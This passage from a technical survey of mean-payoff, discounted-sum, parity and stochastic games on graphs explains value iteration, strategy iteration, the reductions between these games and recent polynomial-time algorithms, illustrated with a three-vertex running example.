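This gives μ and optimal strategies for the game with jumps. From some original vertices, Player 2 cannot force Player 1's strategy to use a jump, and these vertices also have value μ in the original game. The reduction removes them, together with Player 1's attractor to them, and repeats on the remaining vertices. The value of each remaining vertex is the smaller of μ and its value in the remaining game. Every round removes at least one vertex, so there are at most n rounds.

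Dorfman and Zwick proved that recovering optimal strategies from the values of a mean-payoff game is equivalent to solving the game. No polynomial algorithm for solving these games was known at the time, so the equivalence gave reason to expect strategy recovery to be hard. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues computes both exact values and optimal positional strategies in polynomial time, so strategies can now be recovered from the values in polynomial time too.

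## Discounted-sum objectives

A gain or loss in the first thousand moves has no effect on a mean payoff. A *discounted sum*, by contrast, gives the early moves the most influence. If the weights along a play are w₀, w₁, w₂, … and the discount factor is λ, with 0 < λ < 1, the payoff is

w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + …

This sum always converges, and its absolute value is at most W/(1 − λ), where W is again the largest absolute value of any weight. In economics, λ reflects an interest rate. At 5 per cent a year, a payment due in a year is worth 1/1.05, or about 0.95, of the same payment today. The factor can also be the probability that the game continues after each move, and then the discounted sum is the expected total. Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 had a chance of stopping after each move.

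### Shapley's equations

If a play starts with an edge of weight w from u to v, its payoff is w plus λ times the payoff of the rest, which is a play from v. This suggests that the values satisfy the following equations, which Shapley introduced in a more general form for stochastic games:

- val(u) is the largest w + λ · val(v) over all edges from u to v with weight w, if u belongs to Player 1;
- val(u) is the smallest such number, if u belongs to Player 2.

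Shapley's equations have exactly one solution. The equations for mean-payoff biases look similar but have many, since adding the same constant to every bias gives another solution. Let F be the operation that takes a number x(v) for each vertex, puts these numbers in place of val(v) on the right-hand sides of Shapley's equations, and returns the results. Suppose two lists x and y differ by at most δ at every vertex. Then each option w + λx(v) differs from w + λy(v) by at most λδ, so the largest or smallest option also differs by at most λδ. F is therefore a *contraction*, an operation that shrinks the distance between any two lists by at least a fixed factor.

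If x and y are both solutions, F leaves them unchanged, so their distance δ is at most λδ. This is only possible if δ = 0, so there is at most one solution. A solution exists because, if we apply F repeatedly to any starting list, the changes shrink at least as fast as the powers of λ, so the lists converge to a solution.

To see that the solution x gives the values, let Player 1 always take an edge that attains the maximum. Then x(v₀) ≤ w₀ + λx(v₁) for the first move of any resulting play, whoever makes it. Applying the same inequality to the next moves gives

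x(v₀) ≤ w₀ + λw₁ + … + λᵏ⁻¹wₖ₋₁ + λᵏx(vₖ).

The last term tends to zero as k grows, so Player 1 gets at least x(v₀). Similarly, Player 2 can hold the payoff to at most x(v₀) by always taking an edge that attains the minimum. Both strategies are positional and optimal from every vertex.

Positional strategies suffice even though the opening moves count towards the payoff. Those moves add a fixed amount and multiply the rest of the payoff by a power of λ, so they do not change which continuation is better.

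### How the optimal moves depend on the discount factor

For the running example, the equations are

val(a) = max(1 + λ · val(a), 6 + λ · val(b)),
val(b) = min(−2 + λ · val(a), λ · val(c)),
val(c) = 3 + λ · val(b).

Take λ = 1/2, and suppose that Player 1 moves from a to b and Player 2 moves from b to a. Then val(a) = 6 + val(b)/2 and val(b) = −2 + val(a)/2, so val(a) = 20/3, val(b) = 4/3 and val(c) = 11/3. Neither player does better by switching to another edge. The loop at a would give Player 1 only 13/3, and moving from b to c would give 11/6, which is worse for Player 2 than 4/3. Since the solution is unique, these are the values. From a, Player 1 can therefore meet the threshold 20/3 but not the threshold 7, which Player 1 would reach only if Player 2 played suboptimally, for example by always moving from b to c.

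Under the mean payoff, Player 2's optimal move from b was to c. For discounted sums, the best move depends on λ. If Player 2 always moves to a, then val(b) = −2 + 6λ + λ² · val(b), and if Player 2 always moves to c, then val(b) = 3λ + λ² · val(b). The solutions are

(6λ − 2)/(1 − λ²) for moving to a, and 3λ/(1 − λ²) for moving to c.

The first is smaller when 6λ − 2 < 3λ, that is, when λ < 2/3. Moving to a rather than c reduces Player 1's immediate reward by 2 but increases the next reward by 3. Player 2 should therefore move to a only if the delay makes the 3 worth less than 2. At λ = 2/3 both moves give val(b) = 18/5, and above 2/3 Player 2 should move to c, as under the mean payoff. Player 1 should move from a to b for every discount factor.

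Larger games can have several switching points. Bertrand and colleagues analyse a five-vertex game in which optimal moves change at three discount factors. One of them is 1 − √2/2, or about 0.293, so a switching point can be irrational even when all the weights are integers.

### Value iteration

*Value iteration* computes the values by applying F repeatedly, usually starting from 0 at every vertex. After k rounds, the results are the values of the game that stops after k moves. For λ = 1/2, the running example gives the following numbers.

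| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 6.625 | 1.125 | 3.625 |
| 6 | 6.5625 | 1.3125 | 3.5625 |
| Limit | 20/3 | 4/3 | 11/3 |

The largest error in each row starts at 20/3 and halves every round. We can therefore settle most thresholds quickly, stopping once the distance between the estimate and the threshold exceeds the possible error. But this never happens if the threshold equals the value. For example, the estimates at a stay below 20/3 forever, although Player 1 can guarantee 20/3.

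As with mean payoffs, the exact values can be recovered from approximations because they are fractions with bounded denominators. Two optimal positional strategies produce a lasso, and summing the geometric series for its cycle gives the value as an explicit fraction. If λ = p/q, every value is a multiple of 1/D, where D is qⁿ⁻¹ times the product of the numbers qʲ − pʲ for j from 1 to n. Once the error is below 1/(2D), rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/D gives the exact value. In the running example, D = 4 · 1 · 3 · 7 = 84, and eleven rounds are enough.

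The number of digits of D is polynomial, on the order of n² times the number of digits of q. The number of rounds is roughly proportional to this digit count multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). Large weights add few rounds because only their number of digits matters, whereas the k-move method for mean payoffs needs a number of rounds proportional to W. But value iteration is slow when the discount factor is close to 1. With λ = 1/2, one round halves the error bound, but with λ = 0.999999, halving it takes about 693,000 rounds. Each further 9 multiplies this number by about ten while adding only one digit to the input, so the method is pseudo-polynomial.

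### Strategy iteration

Instead of improving estimates of the values, *strategy iteration*, another name for strategy improvement, improves a positional strategy of Player 1.

1. Choose any positional strategy σ for Player 1.
2. Compute the payoff val_σ(v) that σ guarantees from each vertex v.
3. Look for improving edges, which are edges of Player 1 from u to v with weight w such that w + λ · val_σ(v) > val_σ(u).
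4. If there are none, stop. Otherwise, switch to an improving edge at one or more vertices and return to step 2.

In step 2, only Player 2 still has choices, and linear programming can find the best response. Lu and colleagues give a more direct method based on lassos, which consist of an opening walk followed by a closed walk repeated forever. For every length up to n and every pair of vertices, the method computes the best discounted sum of a walk of that length between them. It then combines each opening with each closed walk and keeps the best result.

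Suppose λ = 0.9 in the running example and Player 1 starts by always looping at a. This guarantees 10 from a, and Player 2's best response from b is to move to a, which gives 7. Moving from a to b would therefore give Player 1 6 + 0.9 · 7 = 12.3, so Player 1 switches to that edge. Player 2's best response is now to move to c, and the guarantees rise to about 18.8 at a and 14.2 at b. Looping once at a would now give only about 17.9, so the method stops. The new guarantee at a is well above 12.3 because that value was calculated as if Player 1 would go back to looping at a.

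A switch never lowers a guarantee. Let F_σ′ be the version of F in which Player 1 must follow the new strategy σ′. Applying F_σ′ to the old guarantees raises those at the vertices where σ′ chooses a new edge and lowers none. Further applications never lower the numbers, which converge to the guarantees of σ′. No strategy can therefore occur twice, so the method must stop. When it does, the guarantees satisfy Shapley's equations, so they are the values.

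### How many rounds strategy iteration takes

The argument above limits the number of rounds only by the number of positional strategies, which may be exponential. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, prove a much better bound for the version that switches to the best edge at every vertex. With n vertices and m edges, it takes at most

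O((m/(1 − λ)) · log(n/(1 − λ)))

rounds, even if some moves are random. Yinyu Ye had already proved a bound larger by a factor of n for one-player games, using linear programming. No similarly compact linear program was available for two players, so Hansen and colleagues replaced it with a direct argument about values.

Strategy iteration permanently excludes bad edges one after another. The *loss* of a Player 1 edge from u to v with weight w is val(u) − (w + λ · val(v)). If G is the largest loss of any edge in the current strategy, the strategy falls short of the optimal values by at most G + λG + λ²G + … = G/(1 − λ). Each round of strategy iteration gains at least as much as a round of value iteration, so it multiplies the shortfall by at most λ. Once λᵏ < 1 − λ, the shortfall after k rounds is less than G. From then on, the strategy cannot use the edge with loss G, because using it would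 make the shortfall at its start vertex at least G.

If λ is fixed, the number of rounds is polynomial in n and m and does not depend on the weights. This gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for such games with a fixed discount factor. If λ is part of the input, the guarantee is much weaker. With λ = 1/2, two rounds are enough to exclude an edge, but with λ = 0.999999, the proof guarantees an exclusion only within almost 14 million rounds.

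Strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds when λ is close to 1. Friedmann (2011) proves this for two common switching rules in *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms*. The first rule switches to the edge that currently looks best at each vertex, and the second chooses the combination of improving switches that produces the best new strategy. Friedmann's hard examples are parity games, but they carry over because strategy iteration goes through the same steps on the corresponding mean-payoff and discounted games. The bound of Hansen and colleagues implies that the hard games for the first rule must have discount factors exponentially close to 1.

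On these games, the algorithm counts in binary. As *The discrete strategy improvement algorithm for parity games and complexity measures* (2012) describes, the strategy encodes n bits, all initially 0, and each round increases the number by one. A game of size proportional to n² therefore takes at least 2ⁿ rounds. Another rule, Cunningham's, goes through the possible switches in a fixed circular order, so each is eventually considered, but *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013) gives discounted games of size proportional to n on which it also needs at least 2ⁿ steps.

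A short series of switches always exists, at least in parity games. Friedmann shows that n rounds are enough if one switches only to edges of a particular optimal strategy, but this requires knowing that strategy in advance.

Choosing switches at random gives a better guarantee. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, analyses an algorithm that removes a random edge that Player 1's current strategy does not use, then solves the remaining game recursively. If the removed edge would improve the result, the algorithm switches to it and starts again from the improved strategy. If Player 1 has n vertices with two edges each, the expected number of improvements is at most e^(2√n), whatever the discount factor. For n = 100, this bound is about 500 million, while Player 1 has about 10³⁰ positional strategies.

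*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) helps explain why strategy iteration is nevertheless fast in practice. In its model, an adversary chooses the graph, the discount factor λ and the weights, and each weight then receives a little random noise. A variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average, even if λ is very close to 1, so the slow examples depend on precisely tuned weights. The polynomial grows as the noise becomes more concentrated. The result does not extend to games with random moves, where an earlier lower bound shows that strategy iteration can remain slow despite the noise.

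The exponential examples apply to particular rules and do not show that the games themselves are hard. Asadi and colleagues cite a recent exponential lower bound for the switch-everywhere rule that holds even with one player and no randomness, but the lasso method above solves such games in polynomial time. For two players, the 2026 algorithm of Lu and colleagues takes a polynomial number of operations that does not depend on λ.

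### Hitting a target exactly

The problem becomes much harder if we change "at least" to "exactly", even without an opponent. If Player 1 chooses between two weights at every move, we can decide whether the discounted sum can be at least t by checking the sequence that always uses the larger weight. The *target discounted-sum problem* is to decide whether some infinite sequence of the two weights has a discounted sum of exactly t, where t, λ and the weights are rational. Jean-François Raskin raised this problem, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can solve every instance of it. Boker, Henzinger and Otop solve several special cases and connect the problem to other parts of mathematics in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025), a revised version of a 2015 paper.

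To guarantee at least a given payoff, a player needs to know only the best payoff available from each vertex. Guaranteeing an exact payoff also requires the player not to exceed it, so the player has to keep track of the amount still needed. In the running example with λ = 1/2, Player 1 can guarantee at least 20/3 from a but cannot force exactly 20/3. If Player 1 moves to b, Player 2 can keep moving to c, which brings the total to 7. If Player 1 loops at a first, no continuation can reach 20/3.

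Boker and colleagues first simplify the weights. Subtracting the smaller weight from both and then dividing by their difference turns them into 0 and 1, with a corresponding change to the target. The sequence then consists of digits d₁, d₂, d₃, …, and, after one more rescaling of the target to a number s, the question is whether

s = d₁/β + d₂/β² + d₃/β³ + …, where β = 1/λ.

This works like decimal notation, but with base β and only the digits 0 and 1. For λ = 2/5, β = 5/2.

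We can find the digits one at a time by tracking a *gap*, which starts at s. At each step, we multiply the gap by β and subtract the next digit. When β > 2, the product determines that digit. If the product is at least 1, the digit must be 1, because all later digits together can contribute at most 1/(β − 1), which is less than 1. Otherwise, the digit must be 0.

In base 5/2, the target 10/21 gives the product 25/21, so the first digit is 1 and the gap becomes 4/21. The next product is 10/21, so the second digit is 0 and the gap returns to 10/21. The expansion is therefore 0.101010…, and the answer is yes. For the target 1/2, the gaps are 1/4, 5/8, 9/16, 13/32, 1/64 and so on. The denominator doubles at every step, so no gap can occur twice. After twelve digits, the gap is 6445/8192, or about 0.79, but the later digits can contribute at most 2/3, so the answer is no.

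The gaps could also stay within range forever without repeating. The answer would then be yes, but the procedure would run forever. It always stops when the answer is no. Boker and colleagues also show how to check, using polynomial memory, whether the digits eventually repeat, so the only difficult case is expansions that never repeat. In base 5/2, nobody knows whether any rational number has such an expansion with only the digits 0 and 1. If none does, the problem is decidable for this base.

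If λ is at least 1/2, the base β is at most 2 and every number from 0 to 1/(β − 1) has an expansion, so it is enough to check whether the target is in this range. This test requires that Player 1 can choose freely at every move. If Player 1 can choose only at every other move, the effective discount factor is λ². A factor of 2/3 then becomes 4/9, which is below 1/2, and the problem is hard again. The problem is also decidable for finite sequences, and it is decidable when β is an integer because the denominators of the gaps then stop growing.

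The step from one gap to the next is a *piecewise affine map*, a function that applies a different formula of the form cx + d on each of several intervals. Boker and colleagues show that if the target problem is undecidable, then so is the problem of whether repeatedly applying such a map takes one given number to another. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) calls this reachability problem one of the most basic open problems in the theory of dynamical systems, and *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) notes that it is open even for maps with two pieces. The corresponding problem for maps of the plane is undecidable.

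In September 2026 the target problem was still open, but Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues solved a version with random sequences in *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026). They compute the probability that the weights along a random walk through a finite graph have a discounted sum of exactly t. The original problem is hard because of sequences along which the amount still needed to reach t takes infinitely many different values. The probability that a random walk produces such a sequence and hits t is zero. A finite automaton can recognise the remaining sequences that hit t by storing the amount still needed. It has pseudo-polynomially many states, so the computation takes pseudo-polynomial time.

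The same automaton helps solve two-player games in which Player 1 must use finite memory to force a discounted sum of exactly t, whatever strategy Player 2 uses. Combining the automaton with the arena gives a safety game in which Player 1 has to keep the amount still needed within a finite set. Solving this game decides the question in pseudo-polynomial time. Finite memory can be a severe restriction, as Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues show with a one-player game with random moves in which an infinite-memory strategy hits the target with probability 1, while every finite-memory strategy hits it with probability 0. Without the restriction to finite memory, the two-player problem is at least as hard as the original target problem.

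## Reductions between these objectives and the search for a polynomial-time algorithm

Polynomial-time translations turn any parity game into a mean-payoff game, any mean-payoff game into a discounted game, and any discounted game into a *simple stochastic game*, in which chance makes some of the moves. A polynomial-time algorithm for one kind of game therefore also gives one for the kinds before it in this sequence. For decades nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these games, until one for mean-payoff games appeared in November 2026.

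### From parity to mean payoff

In a parity game with n vertices, each edge leaving a vertex of priority p gets the weight (−n)ᵖ. Even priorities then produce gains for Player 1 and odd ones produce losses, and the weights grow fast enough that one visit to a high priority outweighs a whole cycle of lower ones.

Let p be the largest priority on a cycle that repeats no vertex. If p is even, at least one edge has weight nᵖ. The cycle has at most n − 1 other edges, each with weight at least −nᵖ⁻¹, so the sum is at least nᵖ − (n − 1)nᵖ⁻¹ = nᵖ⁻¹, which is positive. If p is odd, the sum is negative by the same calculation. A positional strategy that wins the parity game for Player 1 allows only cycles whose largest priority is even, so it also guarantees a positive mean payoff. Similarly, a winning strategy for Player 2 forces a negative mean payoff. Player 1 can therefore guarantee a mean payoff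 of at least 0 exactly when Player 1 wins the parity game.

In the running example, the edges from a, b and c get the weights 9, −3 and −27. The loop at a averages 9, the cycle through a and b averages 3, and the cycle through b and c averages −15. Player 2 moves from b to c, so b and c have the value −15. Player 1 stays on the loop at a, so a has the value 9. With threshold 0, Player 1 wins from a and Player 2 wins from b and c, as in the parity game.

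The largest weight is about nᵈ, where d is the largest priority. It has about d · log n binary digits, so the translation takes polynomial time. But the energy algorithm's running time is proportional to the largest weight, so it would need about m · nᵈ⁺¹ steps. Solving parity games quickly this way requires an algorithm for mean-payoff games whose running time depends on the weights only through their number of digits, if at all.

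### From mean payoff to discounted sum

If the weights along a play average x, the discounted sum is close to x/(1 − λ) when the discount factor λ is close to 1. Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − λ should therefore approximate the mean-payoff value, and the error is easy to bound.

Let Sₖ be the sum of the first k weights. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + … = (1 − λ)(S₁ + λS₂ + λ²S₃ + …).

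If Player 1 uses a positional strategy that is optimal for the mean payoff, Sₖ is at least k · val(v) − 2nW, with W again the largest absolute weight. Putting this bound into the formula shows that the discounted sum is at least val(v)/(1 − λ) − 2nW. Player 2 can enforce the matching upper bound, so

|(1 − λ) · val_λ(v) − val(v)| ≤ 2nW(1 − λ),

where val_λ is the discounted value. With λ = 1 − 1/(4n³W), the error is at most 1/(2n²). Different mean-payoff values are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, so only one of them is close enough. In the running example this factor is 647/648, and multiplying the discounted values by 1/648 gives about 1.506, 1.499 and 1.501 for a, b and c. The only fraction with a denominator of at most 3 that is within 1/18 of these numbers is 3/2.

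The translation again takes polynomial time, because λ has few digits. Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor, but its running time bound grows with 1/(1 − λ), which here equals 4n³W, so it is pseudo-polynomial when applied to the translated game. For the parity weights 9, −3 and −27, 1/(1 − λ) is 2,916.

### From discounted sum to a game of chance

Anne Condon analysed the complexity of simple stochastic games in 1992. In these games, some vertices belong to Player 1, some to Player 2, and the rest are *random vertices*, where the token takes each outgoing edge with a fixed probability. Player 1 tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target. The threshold problem is to decide whether Player 1 can guarantee reaching it with at least a given probability.

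We can turn a discounted game into such a game by treating the discount factor λ as the probability that play continues. We rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and put a random vertex in the middle of every edge. From this vertex, the token continues along the edge with probability λ. Otherwise the game stops at either the target or a losing vertex, and the rescaled weight determines the probability of each. For λ = 1/2, the edges of the running example become the following.

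| Edge | Weight | Rescaled | Continue | Target | Losing vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to a | 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 5/16 |
| a to b | 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b to a | −2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b to c | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| c to b | 3 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 3/16 |

The game continues past the first i moves with probability λⁱ, the same factor by which the discounted sum multiplies the next weight. The probability of reaching the target is therefore (1 − λ) times the discounted sum of the rescaled weights. Player 1 can guarantee a probability of 2/3 from a, 1/3 from b and 23/48 from c, which correspond to the discounted values 20/3, 4/3 and 11/3.

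Simple stochastic games are a special case of mean-payoff games with random vertices. Lu and colleagues note that it is enough to put a loop of weight 1 on the target and give all other edges weight 0, so that the long-run average is 1 if the token reaches the target and 0 otherwise. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, prove that mean-payoff games with random vertices also reduce to simple stochastic games, which makes the two problems polynomial-time equivalent. This holds whether the input gives the numbers in binary or in unary, where writing the number one million takes a million symbols.

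*A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2016) points out that, given the result for unary numbers, a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for games with random vertices would already give a polynomial one, because a pseudo-polynomial algorithm runs in polynomial time on unary input. Random vertices can simulate large numbers, so large numbers are not what makes these games hard. For example, the probability that thirty coin tosses all come up heads is about one in a billion. This argument fails without random vertices, and mean-payoff games had a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, due to Zwick and Paterson, for three decades before they had a polynomial one.

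### Subexponential and smoothed bounds

The first algorithms to improve on exponential time regardless of the size of the weights were randomized. In 1995 Walter Ludwig gave an algorithm that solves simple stochastic games in expected time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of vertices, provided each vertex has two outgoing edges. Henrik Björklund and Sergei Vorobyov later found a subexponential algorithm for mean-payoff games.

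Halman, in *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games*, explains such bounds by showing that these games are *LP-type problems*, an abstract version of linear programming in which a few constraints determine the optimum. An algorithm by Micha Sharir and Emo Welzl removes a random constraint, solves the remaining problem recursively, and checks whether the solution violates the removed constraint. Since only a few constraints matter, the solution usually satisfies it. Halman used this approach to obtain the first bounds for simple stochastic, discounted and mean-payoff games that are subexponential and independent of the length of the numbers. The random removal of edges that Zwick analysed in 2026 follows the same principle.

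The smoothed bounds for strategy iteration, which assume random noise in the weights, took several attempts to prove. According to Asadi and colleagues, a 2011 paper claimed smoothed polynomial time for mean-payoff games, but the claim was wrong and was later retracted. In 2024 Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra recovered the result for *ergodic* games, in which every vertex has the same value, as in the running example, proving that strategy iteration is fast with high probability. In 2026 Asadi and colleagues and, independently, Loff and Skomra extended the result to all arenas.

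Asadi and colleagues also bound the expected running time, which is a stronger guarantee than the usual high-probability bound. The usual bound allows a time limit that grows polynomially with 1/ε, where ε is the probability of exceeding it. Suppose that an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 2^(−n/2) of all noise patterns and is fast on the others. It meets the usual standard, yet its expected time is at least 2^(n/2). A randomised algorithm could stop a slow run and try again with new random choices, but here the noise is part of the input, so the algorithm cannot redraw it.

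Their method restarts strategy iteration with the discount factors 1 − e⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Beyond a certain factor, the optimal positional strategies of a discounted game stop changing and are also optimal for the mean payoff. In the running example this happens at 2/3, so the first factor, about 0.63, is too small and the second, about 0.86, is large enough. An adversary can push the critical factor extremely close to 1 by making two strategies almost equally good, but random noise makes such near-ties unlikely.

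### Why the parity algorithms did not carry over

The 2017 quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games raised hopes of a similar algorithm for mean-payoff games, which have similar positional strategies and certificates. The natural way to transfer it was through universal graphs. *Parity games, the quasipolynomial era* explains that universal trees are universal graphs for parity objectives, and that the idea works for any objective where both players have positional winning strategies.

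A *universal graph* for an objective and a number n is a graph whose infinite paths all satisfy the objective and into which every n-vertex graph with this property can be mapped so that each edge goes to an edge with the same label. Its vertices can label the vertices of a game, just as the leaves of a universal tree can, and a smaller universal graph gives a faster algorithm.

For mean payoff with threshold 0, the credits of energy games provide such a graph. Its vertices are the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, nW, and an edge of weight w leads from credit e to credit e′ whenever e + w ≥ e′. The total weight along any path is then at least −nW, so the mean payoff is at least 0. Conversely, any graph with n vertices and no negative cycle maps into this one by sending each vertex to its energy value. The algorithm of Brim and colleagues is the label-raising procedure applied to this graph.

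In 2020, Nathanaël Fijalkow, Paweł Gawrychowski and Pierre Ohlmann showed that the graph's dependence on W can drop only from W to W^(1 − 1/n), which is still 2ⁿ⁻¹ when W = 2ⁿ. For games with few different weights, they showed that the exponent in the graph's size must grow linearly with the number of weights. Universal graphs therefore cannot give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games. Parity games avoid the problem because a higher priority overrides any number of lower ones, so a label needs only a short list of coordinates in order of importance. With arbitrary weights, many small gains can cancel one large loss, so the labels must distinguish far more totals.

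### Searching for a fixed point

Another approach is to search for the solution of Shapley's equations, which is a *fixed point* of the operation F, meaning a list of numbers that F leaves unchanged. Applying F to two lists brings them closer in the *maximum norm*, which measures their largest difference at any vertex. Value iteration applies F repeatedly and is slow when λ is close to 1. A better search would choose each list so that applying F to it rules out a large part of the remaining search space.

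Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2024 that a polynomial number of evaluations is enough, but their method needed exponential time to decide where to evaluate. Feodorov and Haslebacher reduced the total time in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), which describes the result as the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic and mean-payoff games. The algorithm's running time is |G| to a power of order √n, where |G| is the length of the input.

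Soleymani and Farina (2026) reduced the running time further in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, for every coordinate, it moves one of the cube's two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the side length. It can always move at least one of the two without excluding the fixed point, because the fixed point cannot be close to both. After 104 rounds, a cube that started with side 1 has a side of less than a millionth.

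The hard part is finding which face is safe. The algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves, fixes one half at the centre of the box and solves the smaller fixed-point problem for the other, then swaps the halves and repeats. The two solutions identify the unsafe faces only if the fixed point lies extremely close to them. A procedure called *boosting* takes a majority vote over many such weak answers to produce one that is reliable even when the fixed point is further from the faces. Each level of recursion halves the number of coordinates, so d coordinates require only about log d levels, and the total time is log(1/ε) raised to a power of order log² d, where ε is the permitted error. This solves simple stochastic games exactly in quasi-polynomial time, because rounding a sufficiently accurate approximation gives the true values.

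OpenAI had obtained a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm at about the same time. On October 6, 2026, it released 722 manuscripts. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that they solve 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One manuscript, dated October 5, gives a deterministic algorithm that finds all vertices with a value of at least 0 in a mean-payoff game with any number of random vertices. Lu and colleagues give its running time as 2^(O(log² L)), or L^(O(log L)), for an input of length L. Other manuscripts in the release cover mean-payoff games without chance and mean-payoff parity games.

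Soleymani and Farina explain that the OpenAI algorithms rely on F being *monotone*: if some vertices become more valuable to Player 1, no other vertex becomes less valuable. Their own algorithm does not need this property and works for every *nonexpansive* map, meaning one that never increases distances in the maximum norm.

### Halving the gap between two strategies

In November 2026, Lu and colleagues improved the running time for games without random vertices from quasi-polynomial to polynomial. Their main algorithm solves discounted games in a number of operations that does not depend on the weights or on how close the discount factor λ is to 1.

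This algorithm keeps a positional strategy for each player, whereas ordinary strategy iteration improves the strategy of only one. Player 1's strategy guarantees a payoff of at least L(v) from each vertex v, and Player 2's strategy keeps the payoff to at most U(v), so the value of v lies between L(v) and U(v). Both bounds are easy to compute because fixing one player's strategy leaves only the other player with choices. Let D be the largest difference U(v) − L(v) over all vertices. A round proceeds as follows.

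1. Take the midpoints y(v) = (L(v) + U(v))/2 as estimates of the values.
2. Give each edge from u to v with weight w the *offset* w + λ · y(v) − y(u), the amount by which taking this edge exceeds the estimate at u.
3. Set H = D/4 and find corrections x(u) that equal the best available sum of an offset and the correction at the next vertex, cut off at H and −H.
4. Let Player 1 switch to the best edge in step 3 wherever y + x − H is greater than L, and let Player 2 do so wherever y + x + H is less than U.

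Suppose λ = 1/2 in the running example and both players start with the wrong move, so Player 1 loops at a and Player 2 moves from b to c.

| After round | Player 1 at a | Player 2 at b | L at a, b, c | U at a, b, c | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loop | to c | 2, −1, 5/2 | 7, 2, 4 | 5 |
| 1 | to b | to c | 20/3, 4/3, 11/3 | 7, 2, 4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | to b | to a | 20/3, 4/3, 11/3 | 20/3, 4/3, 11/3 | 0 |

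In the first round, the midpoints are 9/2, 1/2 and 13/4, and H is 5/4. At a, the edge to b has offset 7/4 and the loop has offset −5/4. The corrections are 5/4, 1 and 1. At a, y + x − H is 9/2, which is greater than 2, so Player 1 switches to b. At b, y + x + H is 11/4, which is not less than 2, so Player 2 keeps the move to c. In the second round, Player 2 switches as well, and the two bounds become equal.

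To see why D at least halves, consider the numbers z = y + x − H. Wherever z exceeds L, the correction is above −H, so the lower cut-off has no effect there. For the edge that Player 1 then chooses, and for every edge of Player 2, the offset plus x(v) is at least x(u). A short calculation gives

w + λz(v) − z(u) = (offset + x(v) − x(u)) + (1 − λ)(H − x(v)),

and neither term on the right is negative. One move along such an edge therefore keeps Player 1's prospects at z or better. Where Player 1 retains the old move, L provides the same kind of guarantee. Combining these bounds over the whole play shows that the new strategy guarantees at least the larger of L and z from every vertex. In the same way, Player 2's new strategy keeps the payoff to at most y + x + H. These two limits are 2H apart, which is half of D.

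Halving alone does not bound the number of rounds by a polynomial in the number of vertices and edges, since D might start out huge and end up tiny. However, the form of the guarantees limits the possible sizes of D. Two positional strategies produce a lasso, so every guarantee is a sum of at most n terms of the form λʰw or λʰw/(1 − λᵇ), with h < n and b ≤ n. D is a difference of two such sums, and there are only mn(n + 1) terms to choose from, or 60 in the running example.

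In a simpler case, suppose the only terms are 1 and a billion, and a sum can use at most six of them, repeats included, with plus or minus signs. The sum's size is then either at most 6 or between roughly one and six billion. Once halving brings D below the upper range, the next possible size is at most 6, so the algorithm skips everything in between. Terms that almost cancel, such as 1,000 and 1,001, produce further ranges, but Lu and colleagues prove there are never more ranges than terms. Each range takes polynomially many halvings to cross, whatever the weights and λ are, so D reaches 0 after polynomially many rounds.

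### Finding the corrections

Step 3 is itself a fixed-point problem. Lu and colleagues solve it with a search method from another OpenAI preprint, the one on strongly polynomial linear programming that Huiberts discusses. Suppose x is the current point, x* is the fixed point of a contraction f, and i is a coordinate in which x and x* are farthest apart. Applying f shrinks this largest gap, so comparing fᵢ(x) with xᵢ shows whether x*ᵢ is higher or lower than xᵢ. In other coordinates, the comparison may give the wrong direction, and the algorithm has no way to identify the reliable coordinates.

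The OpenAI method handles this with a large pool of guesses, called *experts*, about where the fixed point lies. After each evaluation, it gives more weight to the experts consistent with the result, then uses the weights to choose where to evaluate next. The pool is too large to list, but many experts behave identically, so the algorithm can store them in groups.

The search finds only an approximate solution, and its running time depends on the length of the numbers. Lu and colleagues therefore first replace the offsets with short whole numbers that preserve the outcome of every comparison that could matter. The approximation is accurate enough to show which edges attain the maximum or minimum and where the cut-offs apply. Linear programming then finds the exact solution, and a linear formula converts this into a solution for the original offsets.

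The method is only of theoretical interest so far. For d coordinates, the search may need on the order of d⁶⁰ evaluations, ignoring a logarithmic factor, which is about 4 × 10²⁸ even for d = 3. Strategy iteration remains the better choice in practice.

To solve a mean-payoff game, Lu and colleagues compute a discount factor above which the optimal strategies no longer change, solve the discounted game with that factor, and compute the long-run average payoff of the resulting strategies. The factor may be extremely close to 1, so they needed a solver that does not slow down near 1. The threshold problem for mean-payoff games is therefore in P.

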